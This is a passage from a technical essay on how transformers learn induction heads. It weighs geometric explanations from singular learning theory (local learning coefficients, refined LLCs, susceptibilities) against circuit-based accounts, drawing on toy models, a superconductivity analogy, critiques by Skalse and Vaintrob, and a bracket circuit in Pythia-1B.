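A theory of learning would support the levels view more strongly if it derived a simpler landscape from the weights and described that landscape in terms of the circuit. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a theory like this for one part of the induction circuit, the head that copies information from the previous token.

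Lavie and colleagues study a network with a single attention layer and one head. It receives a sequence of random tokens and has to output the previous token at each position. They begin with a Bayesian learner's probabilities for all the weights. For each possible attention pattern, they add up the probabilities of all the weight settings that produce it and take minus the logarithm of the total. The most probable pattern therefore has the lowest value. This is the same kind of quantity as the free energy in singular learning theory, with regions of weights grouped by attention pattern. But they calculate it directly, using approximations for very wide networks, and the LLC doesn't appear.

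The landscape still has a dimension for every pair of positions. All tokens and positions play the same role in the task, and Lavie and colleagues use this symmetry to reduce the landscape to two variables of the kind physicists call order parameters. One measures how much the head attends to every position equally, and the other measures how much it attends to the previous position. The second is closely related to the previous-token score used in circuit research.

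The outcome depends on the type of attention. Standard transformers use softmax, a function that turns a head's matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Attending more to the previous position therefore means attending less to the others, and one variable is enough to describe the pattern. The landscape then has two low points, one for equal attention and one for copying. The equal-attention point is lower with fewer than about 300 training examples, and the copying point is lower with more. At that threshold, the best attention pattern jumps from equal attention to copying, and the loss drops suddenly.

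Their formula suggests why there is a barrier in between. A slight preference for the previous position already requires a noticeable change in the scores but improves the predictions very little. Strengthening an already strong preference requires relatively little further change and improves the predictions a lot. Intermediate patterns therefore require most of the change in the scores while providing little of the improvement in predictions.

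In linear attention, which uses the raw scores without softmax, the change is gradual. With 20 examples, the head contributes nothing. By 100, it attends to all positions equally. A copying pattern begins to appear at around 300 and slowly sharpens, with no second jump. The landscape, which Lavie and colleagues derive from the architecture, explains the difference between the two networks. The task and the finished mechanism can't explain it, because both networks learn the same task and end up with the same kind of head.

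They tested the theory by training networks with Adam, a standard optimiser, and by sampling weights as a Bayesian learner would. Results from both methods closely matched the predictions, including how the threshold moved with sequence length and the number of different tokens. Every softmax network trained with Adam reached the lowest point. Some networks with linear attention did not, and the reported results exclude them.

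This is the best existing example of the two accounts as levels of one explanation. The landscape follows from the weights, its variables describe what a head does, and it predicts when the behaviour will change. "Phase transition" also has its strict meaning here, unlike in most work on induction heads.

However, the theory covers only a small part of the transition. It models a network with one layer and one head, and leaves out the matching and copying that an induction head performs. The network learns from labelled answers to an artificial copy task rather than by predicting the next token of real text, and all its tokens are random and independent. Lavie and colleagues outline an extension to several layers and suggest a two-layer transformer as the next step.

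The jump also happens as the amount of data grows, not as training goes on. Each point on their curves is a separate network trained on a fixed set of examples. They point out that a network doesn't move down the slope of their landscape during training, because the optimiser adjusts weights, not attention patterns. A jump between the final states of different networks doesn't imply a jump during the training of any one of them. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, for instance, matching or copying improved smoothly over time when it was the only thing left to learn.

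The same distinction limits what the theory implies about detecting the transition in advance. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the onset of copying in softmax attention gives no advance signal and is intrinsically unpredictable from observation. That may be true when comparing networks trained on larger and larger datasets. But in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the future induction heads began to connect with earlier heads thousands of steps before induction appeared, so a single training run can contain signs that a comparison of finished networks would not show.

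### What sets the length of the plateau

To explain when the transition happens within a single run, a geometric account has to describe the path that gradient descent takes. In the toy circuit from earlier, with loss ½(1 − ab)², the timing depends on the nearly flat region around a = b = 0, where learning is slow. When a and b both started at 0.01, they took 4.6 units of time to get halfway to a working circuit (ab = 0.5).

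The plateau lies near the saddle at a = b = 0. The second derivatives at that point form the table

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | −1 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 |

In the direction where both parts get stronger together, these values give a curvature of −1. Gradient descent leaves the saddle in that direction at an exponential rate equal to the size of the curvature. Both parts grow as 0.01 × eᵗ. At that rate they would reach full strength when eᵗ = 100, at time

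t = ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

The exact solution, which includes the slowdown near the end, reaches the halfway point at ½ ln 9,999, which is also 4.6 to one decimal place. The curvature at the saddle and the starting distance from it are therefore enough to predict the delay. If the parts start ten times weaker, at 0.001, the delay rises to 6.9.

The landscape near the starting point also distinguishes the versions of the circuit with one, two and three parts to learn, which the LLC of the finished solution does not:

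| Parts to learn | Landscape near the starting point | Time to halfway | LLC of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A steady slope | 0.68 | 1/2 |
| Two | A saddle with downward curvature of 1 | 4.6 | 1/2 |
| Three | A saddle with no curvature at all | About 99 | 1/2 |

With three parts, all the second derivatives are zero at the saddle, so the delay depends on the third derivatives. Each part grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength, and takes 1/0.01 − 1, or 99, units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1.

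Measuring the LLC at the saddle instead doesn't distinguish two parts from three. The ordinary loss has no minimum there, but Ji and colleagues' method of comparing the model with its own predictions gives a loss of ½a²b² for two parts and ½a²b²c² for three. Both have an LLC of 1/2 at zero. The number of parts affects only the power of log(1/ε) in the volume formula, which is 1 for two parts and 2 for three, and users of the LLC normally ignore this factor.

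In this example, geometry and mechanism are two descriptions of one cause. The −1 in the table of second derivatives means that the gradient on each part is proportional to the strength of the other, which is the circuit account's explanation that neither part is useful alone. We can calculate the curvature from how the parts interact, and the delay from the curvature. So the levels view works here for the curvature at the saddle, but not for the LLC. A real network has many more directions and passes near many saddles, and nobody has yet measured the saddle before the induction transition well enough to predict how long the plateau will last.

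### The example of superconductivity

Physicists once had a successful coarse theory of a transition years before they knew the mechanism. When some metals are cold enough, they lose all electrical resistance. In 1950, Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau described this change with a single order parameter, ψ, which is zero in the normal metal and non-zero in the superconductor. In the simplest case, with no magnetic field, they wrote the free energy as

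α|ψ|² + ½β|ψ|⁴,

where β is positive and α changes sign at the critical temperature. Above that temperature α is positive, and the lowest point is at ψ = 0. Below it α is negative, and the lowest point moves to |ψ|² = −α/β. Linear attention in Lavie and colleagues' theory begins to attend to its context in the same way, when the curvature of the landscape at zero changes sign as the data increase.

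Ginzburg and Landau did not know what ψ represented physically. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity by showing how electrons form pairs, and two years later Lev Gor'kov derived the 1950 theory from theirs. The derivation identified ψ with a property of the electron pairs, gave formulas for α and β, and showed that the coarse theory holds only near the critical temperature. It also corrected the electric charge in the equations from that of one electron to that of two. Physicists kept using the older theory, which is far easier to apply to problems such as how magnetic fields enter a superconductor.

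If the levels view is right, the geometric account of induction is now roughly where the theory of superconductivity was before 1957. Ginzburg and Landau's theory, however, contained a variable that measured how far the metal had changed, and Gor'kov could look for its counterpart among the electrons. The geometric account lacks such a variable, because the LLC measures the complexity of a solution and no particular value of it corresponds to a working induction circuit. A derivation like Gor'kov's would probably need to use the weights of a two-layer transformer and the statistics of its text to obtain a landscape with variables for previous-token attention, matching and copying, and then show how the LLC depends on those variables.

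Even that might not explain the timing. Ginzburg and Landau's theory describes which state a metal settles into, not how quickly it does so. In 1968 Gor'kov and Gerasim Eliashberg derived a time-dependent version, but it holds only under much more restrictive conditions. A theory of which circuit a Bayesian learner prefers would similarly need a separate derivation to predict when gradient descent builds that circuit.

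## The view that the two accounts compete

In the toy circuit, the long delay before learning depends on the curvature of the loss landscape near the starting point, and that curvature depends on how the parts interact. On the levels view, the curvature and the interaction are two descriptions of one cause. A critic could conclude instead that the parts alone explain the delay, since the LLC doesn't appear in the calculation. If real transformers behave in the same way, the circuit account explains the transition and the LLC merely changes at about the same time. Critics on the other side regard a list of heads as a description of the transition and look to geometry for the explanation.

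### Whether one explanation excludes the other

In 1989 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that an event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. Suppose one investigator traces a house fire to faulty wiring that was enough to start it, and another blames a cigarette. We would ask how the two reports fit together before accepting both. The fire may have needed both causes, one investigator may be wrong, or, very rarely, two fires may have started at once. Kim was mainly concerned with the mind. If events in the brain fully explain why someone's arm went up, it is unclear what is left for the person's reasons to explain.

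Kim's principle gives a short argument against the geometric account. In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, the plateau mostly disappeared when the network had only matching or only copying left to learn. If interactions between subcircuits are enough to make the change sudden, a switch between regions of the loss landscape adds nothing to the explanation.

But the principle applies only to explanations that are complete and independent. The circuit account is incomplete, since it doesn't explain why training builds this circuit rather than another that works equally well. The geometric account may not be independent of the circuit account. Kim allowed an event to have two explanations when one depends on the other, and in the toy circuit the curvature depends on the interaction between the parts. Clamping one part can't easily separate the curvature from the interaction, because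 holding b at 1 changes the loss from ½(1 − ab)² to ½(1 − a)², which removes both the saddle and the need to learn two parts together.

This reply works for the curvature near the saddle but not for the free energy explanation, because the loss and LLC of the finished solution can't account for the toy circuit's delay. In the toy circuit, the free energy and circuit explanations are independent, and only the circuit explanation gets the timing right. A transformer might be different, but defenders of the free energy explanation would have to show that it is.

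In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse makes a similar argument about which solution a network finds. Skalse's own explanation is that a network's architecture gives simple functions far more weight settings than complicated ones, and that training behaves roughly like a random choice among the settings that fit the data. Singular learning theory leads to the same conclusion only if we assume that a low LLC usually goes with a simple function. Skalse thinks this is probably true of neural networks, but also thinks that we no longer need the theory once we assume it.

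Skalse describes a polynomial learner with 15 weights to show that the assumption can fail. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. The learner sees one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. Skalse says x⁴ is the solution with the lowest LLC, although simpler functions fit equally well.

The details of this example are wrong. With one data point, the loss depends only on the output at x = 1, and changing the constant term always changes that output. The loss therefore rises quadratically in one direction, and the LLC is 1/2 for every exact fit. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, the LLC is 5/2 whichever polynomial is correct. But Lau and colleagues' example, in which a random lookup table has a lower LLC than the identity function, does support the same point.

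Daniel Murfet agrees, in the comments on Skalse's post, that such models exist. He replies that the LLC is meant to measure how much information it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a particular model, not how complicated a function is in itself. That seems right, and it means that the LLC can't explain why a transformer learns induction rather than another algorithm until someone has measured it for both in that architecture.

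Skalse's explanation also competes less with singular learning theory than it first appears to. It relies on how much of weight space each function occupies, which free energy also measures. Skalse adds that sudden changes during learning would be hard to study with his approach, and that singular learning theory may well explain some of them, such as grokking.

### Whether one number can explain a particular circuit

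A thought experiment shows that the LLC isn't specific to induction. Suppose we train two copies of a transformer on the same text, but apply a fixed code to the second copy's correct answers, so that it has to continue "green door near green" with "window" instead of "door". If the second copy starts with its output weights rearranged to match the code, its loss will equal the first copy's at every step, and so will its LLC. The LLC therefore can't explain why the first model learns to copy a word while the second learns to replace it with its partner in the code.

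A defender can answer that this difference comes from the data, which both accounts take as given. Researchers can also use refined LLCs, which measure one component or the model's behaviour on a chosen kind of text. Refining by component wouldn't distinguish the two models, because each head has an exact counterpart with the same LLC. Measuring both models on the original text would distinguish them, since only the first model fits it. But the researcher then supplies some of the content by choosing the text.

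Geometric researchers accept that they need more than a single number. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, Murfet argues that differences in degeneracy can reflect qualitatively different ways of modelling the data. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland, the director of Timaeus, presents geometry as a guide to a model's internal structure and describes how refined local learning coefficients (LLCs) helped researchers find a circuit. Given these replies, whether the two accounts compete is an empirical question. If refined measures can identify a circuit that the researcher had not been told about, the content argument is much weaker.

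### Whether the theory applies to networks of realistic size

According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), an important insight of singular learning theory is that the geometry of the loss "controls the behaviour of a learning machine". Watanabe proved results of this kind for a fixed model as the number of samples grows without limit. The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the theorems but doubts that they describe networks with many weights and a realistic amount of data.

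Vaintrob's *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* tests this on a network simple enough to analyse. It has one input, 128 hidden units and 256 weights:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + ... + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

The right answer is always zero. If all the a's are zero, the b's can take any values, so at most 128 directions affect the loss and the LLC is at most 64. Vaintrob originally believed the LLC was exactly 64.

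To see what a learner could detect with limited data, he writes the network's output as a sum of standard curves called Hermite polynomials, each with more wiggles than the one before. The wigglier curves contribute very little. The squared size of the k-th contribution falls roughly as e^(−c√k), where c is a constant. With n samples, a learner can't detect contributions much smaller than 1/n, so it is sensitive only to curves for which

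k < (log n / c)².

The number of directions that matter therefore grows with the square of log n, and Vaintrob expects the estimated LLC to grow the same way. Going from a million samples to a trillion doubles log n, so the estimate should quadruple, whereas in Watanabe's limit it would not change. The results of a sampling experiment fit this pattern, though Vaintrob warns that such measurements are delicate and could be wrong.

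Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob that 64 is not the true LLC, and a reader derived a much lower upper bound. Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintains that the fundamental problem remains. The correction matters for his claim that reaching the limit requires an astronomical amount of data. If the estimate grows with the square of log n, where n is the number of samples, then quartering the limit reduces the number of samples needed to its square root. For example, if reaching 64 took 10²⁰ samples, reaching 16 would take 10¹⁰. The amount of data needed before the theorem applies therefore depends heavily on the network. The same reader noted that the LLC of a comparable linear network doesn't grow with its width, and Vaintrob agreed that the LLC is much lower there.

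Vaintrob's other objection concerns singularities, which are, roughly, minima where the loss isn't shaped like an ordinary bowl. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he points out that Watanabe's results require the singularity to be exact, while almost any small change to a loss function destroys it. For example, a loss of w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, but adding 0.000001w² changes the LLC to 1/2. The two terms are equal when the loss from each is 10⁻¹², so a learner would behave as if the LLC were still 1/4 until it had about a trillion samples.

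The example shows that the LLC as defined can be wrong for any dataset used in practice, while an estimate made at a realistic scale can be right. Vaintrob would agree, since he objects to explaining the estimates by singularities but still thinks they are a sound way to measure the size of a low-loss region. He also accepts the singularity explanation for highly symmetric tasks on linear and shallow quadratic networks, and for networks with around 20 weights.

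He gives two cases in which he thinks the theory fails in practice. One is a network that learns to add numbers as on a clock face, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. A separate theory for networks with many neurons treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, and experiments confirm its predictions. The main term in its free energy comes from an integral over that distribution and is not a rational number, whereas an LLC always is.

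The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The outcome depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. Singular learning theory gives a clean prediction when some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are large. In trained networks, however, most of the values decline gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 100th value is 16 per cent of the first and the 1,000th is still 6 per cent. The values have no natural cutoff beyond which the rest can be treated as zero, and Vaintrob reports that imposing one gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

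Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, offer a partial reply. They divide the patterns in text into modes of different strength and show that modes below a threshold don't affect LLC estimates. The estimate therefore describes a simplified version of the data, and the sampler's inverse temperature sets how much detail that version keeps. This would help explain why researchers get stable estimates at checkpoints that aren't true minima. Vaintrob likes the paper but doesn't think it answers him, because it simplifies the data and then applies the same purely geometric theory to the result.

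The measurement of the induction transition had very coarse resolution. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to 21.7 for their language model, so changes that affect the loss by much less than 1/21.7, or about 0.05 nats, hardly show in their curve. The curve can still reveal real changes in the model, but it was never close to the limit that Watanabe's theorem describes, so the theorem lends little support to their interpretation.

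Vaintrob's objections weaken the geometric explanation of the transition's timing much more than they weaken the LLC as a detector, because the free energy formula's predictions depend on the LLC having settled. In the earlier example with two solutions, halving the difference between their LLCs more than halved the number of samples needed for the switch. The objections don't show that the circuit account is right, since a better theory of free energy could also explain the timing.

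### Learning a circuit piece by piece

The free energy explanation compares complete solutions, but gradient descent may build a circuit from pieces that are each useful early on. Similarly, a combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations, but a thief needs at most 60 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. The correct combination is the same with or without the clicks, so nobody could tell from it alone how long the lock would take to open.

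If circuits form in this way, researchers should study which partial solutions lower the loss, and they can learn little about that from the LLC of the finished solution. The small transformer that Minegishi and colleagues trained, for example, first answered from its weights alone, then made partial use of the context, and finally reached the complete solution. In the toy induction circuit, no partial solution lowers the loss at first, because neither part helps until the other has begun to form.

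Researchers who favor the geometric account can accept all of this. A click is a downhill slope in the loss landscape, so in a broad sense the geometry still controls which circuits form and in what order. They can also examine the landscape of a single subcircuit by holding the rest of the network fixed. In the toy circuit, the curvature of the loss with respect to a is b². As the other part, b, grows from 0.01 to 1, this curvature increases 10,000-fold, from 0.0001 to 1.

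This reply shows that piecemeal learning and geometric control are compatible, but it weakens the claim of geometric control. The LLC for a alone is 1/2 at both values of b, so it does not reflect the change that matters. If "geometry" covers every slope and curve in the landscape, the claim that geometry controls gradient descent is unsurprising, because gradient descent moves downhill by design. The more interesting claim is that a few measurable features of the landscape, including the LLC, control how circuits develop.

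A result by Kaarel Hänni and Vaintrob is hard to assign to either account. *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* presents slides from Hänni's talk on their proof that Bayesian learning with neural networks favours functions that a small circuit can compute. Such a learner needs little training data to learn these functions, even if the network has far more weights than it needs. The result holds only for certain initial probabilities and has other important caveats. It suggests that a Bayesian explanation of why a model learned one algorithm and not another could refer directly to circuit size.

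The result doesn't show that gradient descent will find the small circuit. A comment on the slides gives the example of a function that reports whether an odd number of 1,000 input bits are ones. About 2,000 logic gates can compute this function, which is a small circuit compared with a large network. But on random inputs, a guess based on 999 of the bits is right only half the time. Gradient descent generally struggles with functions like this, where partial solutions are no more accurate than chance.

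### Whether the circuit account is only a description

*Singular Learning Theory and the Geometry of Neural Network Interpretability* (2026) also treats the two accounts as rivals, but favors the geometric one. It argues that circuit researchers observe, name and ablate circuits but have no theory of why they emerge. An explanation would have to show why gradient descent, given some data and an architecture, arrives at one structure and not another. The paper holds that singular learning theory provides this explanation.

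This criticism is fair when an account just lists heads. Someone who reports that two previous-token heads and two induction heads were absent at step 6,500 and present at step 17,000 has only described the transition. Even perfect ablations on the final checkpoint would add only what those heads do once they exist.

But circuit researchers have also tested what affects the transition. Singh and colleagues shortened the plateau by supplying parts of the circuit, and Olsson and colleagues made the transition happen earlier by changing the architecture. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often and how reliably text repeats itself, and found which combinations produce induction heads. These results explain why the heads form under some conditions and not others, but they don't show how induction ranks against every other algorithm the model could have learned.

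Singular learning theory has not yet been shown to fill the gap. Watanabe's theorem is about an idealised Bayesian learner, and nobody has compared the LLC of the induction circuit with that of a rival algorithm in the same transformer. At present, the circuit account better explains why the change is sudden, while the geometric account offers a promising but untested explanation of why the model settles on this solution.

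### The two factual disputes

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the geometry is specific to the circuit. A change in the LLC, or in a refined version of it, might occur only when previous-token and induction heads form, or it might occur whenever the model changes a lot, whatever it is learning. The levels view requires a fairly close match between particular geometric changes and particular mechanisms. If the LLC is a by-product, that match should be loose and should fail when different circuits form under similar conditions.

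The other dispute is about whether the geometry helps cause the transition. Those who favour the geometric explanation expect that gradient descent is more likely to end up in degenerate regions because they are degenerate. They therefore expect that changing the degeneracy would change which circuit forms or when. Their critics expect the circuit to form in the same way as long as its parts, their starting strengths and the data stay the same. Evidence on one dispute doesn't settle the other. A geometric measure could identify the induction circuit perfectly even if the geometry played no part in forming it, and training could favour degenerate solutions in general without favouring induction over anything else.

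## Does the geometry single out the circuit?

If a circuit forming and the geometry changing are the same event, a geometric measure should change when the circuit's heads change and distinguish them from the other heads. To test this, researchers need to compare the geometry with a circuit they found by other means, such as ablation.

The LLC of a whole model does badly on this test. A fall like the one in LM3 can happen without an induction circuit, as it did in Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer model. The circuit can apparently also form without the fall. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports three more training runs of the two-layer model. Every run produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but in some the LLC never showed the fall that defines LM3. The fall occurred in all of Hoogland and colleagues'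 own repeats, and slightly different sampler settings may explain part of the disagreement.

A forum post from May 2026 reports a similar problem in a toy model trained from 20 random seeds. Only about a quarter of the runs had a clean jump, and the LLC drifted about three times as much where no transition occurred. A large movement in that model's LLC was therefore not a reliable sign of a transition.

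A whole-model LLC mixes the effects of every head, so researchers have developed measures for single heads and for particular kinds of text. These are considerably better at singling out the circuit.

### LLCs for one head and one kind of text

A refined LLC applies the usual definition to part of the model or part of the data. The weight-refined LLC of one head treats the loss as a function of that head's weights, with every other weight held fixed. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training mixture. Combining the two gives, for example, the LLC of one head on computer code.

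Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both zero after training, and its loss is a² + b² on prose but only b² on code. On prose, each weight has an LLC of 1/2. On code, b still has an LLC of 1/2, but a has an LLC of zero because changing it doesn't affect the loss. Comparing these refined LLCs shows that a matters only for prose.

The estimation method is the same as before, except that the sampler changes only the chosen head's weights and uses the chosen text. It has the same weaknesses, so the researchers trust its ranking of the heads more than the numbers themselves.

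### Sorting heads by their curves

The two-layer model has 16 heads. The researchers classified them without the LLC, by checking what each head attended to and which predictions suffered most when they ablated it:

| Type | First layer | Second layer | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | Attend to the token before |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | Attends almost entirely to the current token; its purpose is unclear |
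| Induction | 0 | 2 | Continue repeated text |
| Multigram | 5 | 6 | Predict common sequences, including ones with gaps such as "prevent ... from" |

They then estimated each head's LLC throughout training. The curves were similar at first and later diverged, and heads of the same type had curves of similar shape. In the second layer, four clustering algorithms all separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. When set to produce more groups, the algorithms grouped together two multigram heads that both specialise in closing brackets and similar pairs.

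In the first layer, the groups matched the heads' roles less closely. Clustering into only two groups put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. Earlier in training, that head had unusually spread its attention over the spaces in the text, so its curve may reflect its history as well as its final role.

With only eight curves in each layer, clusters can look convincing by chance, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The extra training runs provide a better test. Groups fitted to the original run mostly sorted the heads correctly in the new runs, where different heads performed each role. There were two exceptions, both in the first layer. One previous-token head was placed in the current-token group, and one current-token head didn't stand out.

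The final LLC values also fit the idea that the LLC measures complexity, at least when comparing heads within one model. Among the second layer's multigram heads, those with higher LLCs had memorised more sequences. The induction heads, which follow a simple rule, had low LLCs.

Simpler measures find some of the same structure. At the end of training, ranking the heads by LLC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text. The Hessian trace gave a similar order. So some of what the LLC detects is just how much the model depends on each head. But the LLC curves clearly separated both induction heads from the multigram heads, whereas one of the induction heads was hard to distinguish by ablation or by the Hessian trace.

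### What code revealed about an induction head

The two induction heads, labelled 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text at the end of training. The researchers correctly predicted that induction heads would have higher LLCs on code, where names and syntax often repeat, and that multigram heads would have lower ones, because code contains fewer of the phrases they memorise. On code, the LLC of 1:6 was also well above that of 1:7.

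This suggested that head 1:6 had specialised in the kinds of repetition found in code. To check, the researchers ablated each head and collected the predictions that worsened most. The ones for 1:6 more often involved punctuation and special characters.

The curves on code also suggested that head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before head 1:6. To test this, the researchers ablated one head at a time and measured in-context learning with only the other in place. The improvement that depended on each head came at about the time expected from its LLC curve. This is good evidence that a refined LLC can track the formation of a particular head, including details that the whole-model curve does not show.

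The method still depends on the choice of data. The researchers picked code because they already knew what induction heads do and where repetition is common. With another kind of text, the difference between the two heads might not have appeared.

### A circuit that geometry helped to find

The multigram circuit is the closest example of a researcher using geometry to identify a circuit that nobody had described to them.

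The researchers suspected that the two layers would have to be used together to predict complicated sequences, and that this might displace knowledge of simpler ones. A one-layer transformer can learn only the simpler sequences, so they trained one on the same text and used its predictions as the data for a refined LLC. This LLC measures how much each head in the two-layer model is constrained by the patterns a one-layer model can learn.

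Until about LM3, these LLCs were similar to the ones for ordinary text. After that, they fell relative to the ordinary-text LLCs, with some of the largest falls in the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising, because ablation had shown that these heads were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. The researchers guessed that the heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting the second layer.

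Ablation at two checkpoints supported the guess. At step 8,500, head 0:7 in the first layer helped complete words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end of training, it was mainly involved in closing brackets, as was head 1:5 in the second layer. Some knowledge also moved between layers. For example, a first-layer head initially predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but a second-layer head did so later in training.

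To test the connection directly, the researchers replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1:5. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the point in training they had predicted. For brackets that weren't nested, the effect was small by the end of training. Head 1:5 can apparently close a simple pair by itself but needs input from the first-layer heads when one pair sits inside another.

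Geometry indicated which heads had changed and roughly when, and circuit methods showed what those heads had learned to do. An LLC could not have shown that a head closes nested brackets. The researchers also began with a hypothesis about cooperation between layers and built a dataset to test it. This is still a success for the geometric approach, because the measurement led them to examine heads that ablation alone had given them no reason to suspect.

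The discovery also makes the whole-model curve harder to interpret. Composition scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose during LM4, the stage when the induction heads form. At least two circuits were developing in that stage, so a change in the model's LLC can't be attributed to induction alone. Olsson and colleagues had raised a similar possibility for large models.

### Susceptibilities

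Refined LLCs require researchers to choose one kind of text at a time. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how each head responds to many individual tokens and then looked for patterns in the responses.

They borrowed the idea of susceptibility from physics, where it measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the training data. Let φ be the increase in loss when only one head's weights move away from their trained values. If h is the size of the change in the data, the susceptibility is

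χ = (1/nβ) × the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, at h = 0.

The average is over weights near the trained ones, with the same kind of weighting as in LLC estimation. The average of φ is closely related to the head's refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly how fast that LLC changes as the data change.

Baker and colleagues showed how to calculate the susceptibility without changing the data or retraining the model. It equals minus the covariance between φ and the change in the loss function, so samples of nearby weights are enough to estimate it.

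Once each head's average is subtracted, the sign of the susceptibility for a single token suggests whether a head helps or hinders the prediction of that token. Take the prediction of "door" after "green door near green". If the disturbances of a head that raise the model's overall loss also tend to make "door" less likely, the susceptibility is negative and the head probably helps to predict "door". This is called expression. If the same disturbances make "door" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably works against that prediction, which is called suppression.

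They applied this to the same two-layer model, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, and got a table for each layer with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each table. The first pattern accounts for as much of the variation as possible, the second for as much of the remainder as possible, and so on.

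| Pattern | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Main contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 95.34% | 99.14% | Beginnings of words against endings of words; much the same for every head |
| Second component | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction patterns against endings of words |
| Third component | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly closing brackets |

The second component matches the induction circuit. It has positive values for the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads, and negative values for all the others. Baker and colleagues count the current-token head as part of the circuit, which is a slightly broader definition than usual. In the data, the component separates repeated sequences from the ends of words. The heads in the circuit tend to express repetition, while the others tend to suppress it.

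This match is unlikely to be luck, because there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and the division agreed with the circuit in both layers. The circuit also appeared in the second component in all four training runs examined. Susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in each token's loss after ablation, so the method wasn't simply reproducing the ablation results.

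The second component accounts for less than two per cent of the variation in the first layer and less than half a per cent in the second. The pattern can still be real, but its small share shows that most of the response is common to all the heads. Baker and colleagues could recognise the component as the induction circuit because earlier work had identified the circuit's heads. In an unfamiliar model, researchers would have to decide which small patterns to investigate.

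### A bracket circuit in a larger model

All these results come from a model with about three million weights. Ji and colleagues, who derived both the geometry and the effects of small interventions from a single map, also compared the two in Pythia-1B. They measured all 144 heads and MLPs at all 154 public checkpoints.

The task was to close nested brackets of four kinds. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". Without using geometry, Ji and colleagues identified 26 components that do this in five stages. The earliest components identify each token, and the next track which brackets are open. Later components find which type of bracket is needed, turn it into a prediction and adjust the final output. Removing the directions that record open brackets reduced accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions left it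 between 58 and 63 per cent.

Pythia learned this skill gradually and only in part. At the end of training, it predicts the correct closing bracket about 60 per cent of the time, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which would usually be legal too. The comparison tests whether geometry matches a mechanism in a large model, but not whether geometry detects a sudden transition like induction, because a gradual skill has no sharp change to check the timing against.

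The usual way of estimating the LLC also failed at this scale. With the estimation library's standard settings, the sampler typically moved the weights by about three times their size. All 48 runs left the region where the model's predictions were roughly unchanged, and most estimates were negative. A pull strong enough to keep the sampler close made the loss almost irrelevant. Ji and colleagues therefore used only small disturbances and checked that each preserved the predictions.

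### Total curvature and the number of constrained directions

For small disturbances, their estimate depends on the curvature μ of the loss in each direction:

estimate = ½ × the sum of sμ / (1 + sμ) over all directions.

The researchers choose s, which combines the inverse temperature with the size of the disturbances. When s is small, the estimate is proportional to the total curvature (the trace of the Fisher information). When s is large, each direction with enough curvature contributes about 1/2, so the estimate counts constrained directions, as the LLC is supposed to do.

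A component with one direction of curvature 10 has the same total curvature as a component with ten directions of curvature 1. Their estimates are close when s is 0.01 (0.045 and 0.050), but differ tenfold when s is 1,000 (0.5 and 5).

In Pythia the count kept growing as s increased, because the curvatures decline gradually, with no gap between constrained and unconstrained directions. The count therefore depends partly on where the researchers decide to stop. Vaintrob similarly objected that trained networks have no natural cutoff.

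At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked the components by their estimates and by the effect of ablating them. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads. But they used an s of only 10, where the estimates gave almost the same ranking as total curvature. The result therefore shows that curvature is related to causal importance, but it is little evidence on whether degeneracy in the stricter sense is related to it too.

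On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. This test used only 177 predictions, compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings, and nobody had identified a circuit for natural text. Even so, the drop is a serious problem for using the measure on ordinary documents.

The correlations also depend on how one scales the disturbances to different weights. These figures come from disturbances proportional to the typical size of each group of weights. With disturbances of the same absolute size for every weight, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The LLC as defined doesn't depend on this choice, so the estimates are evidently still far from the theoretical LLC.

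### Change during training

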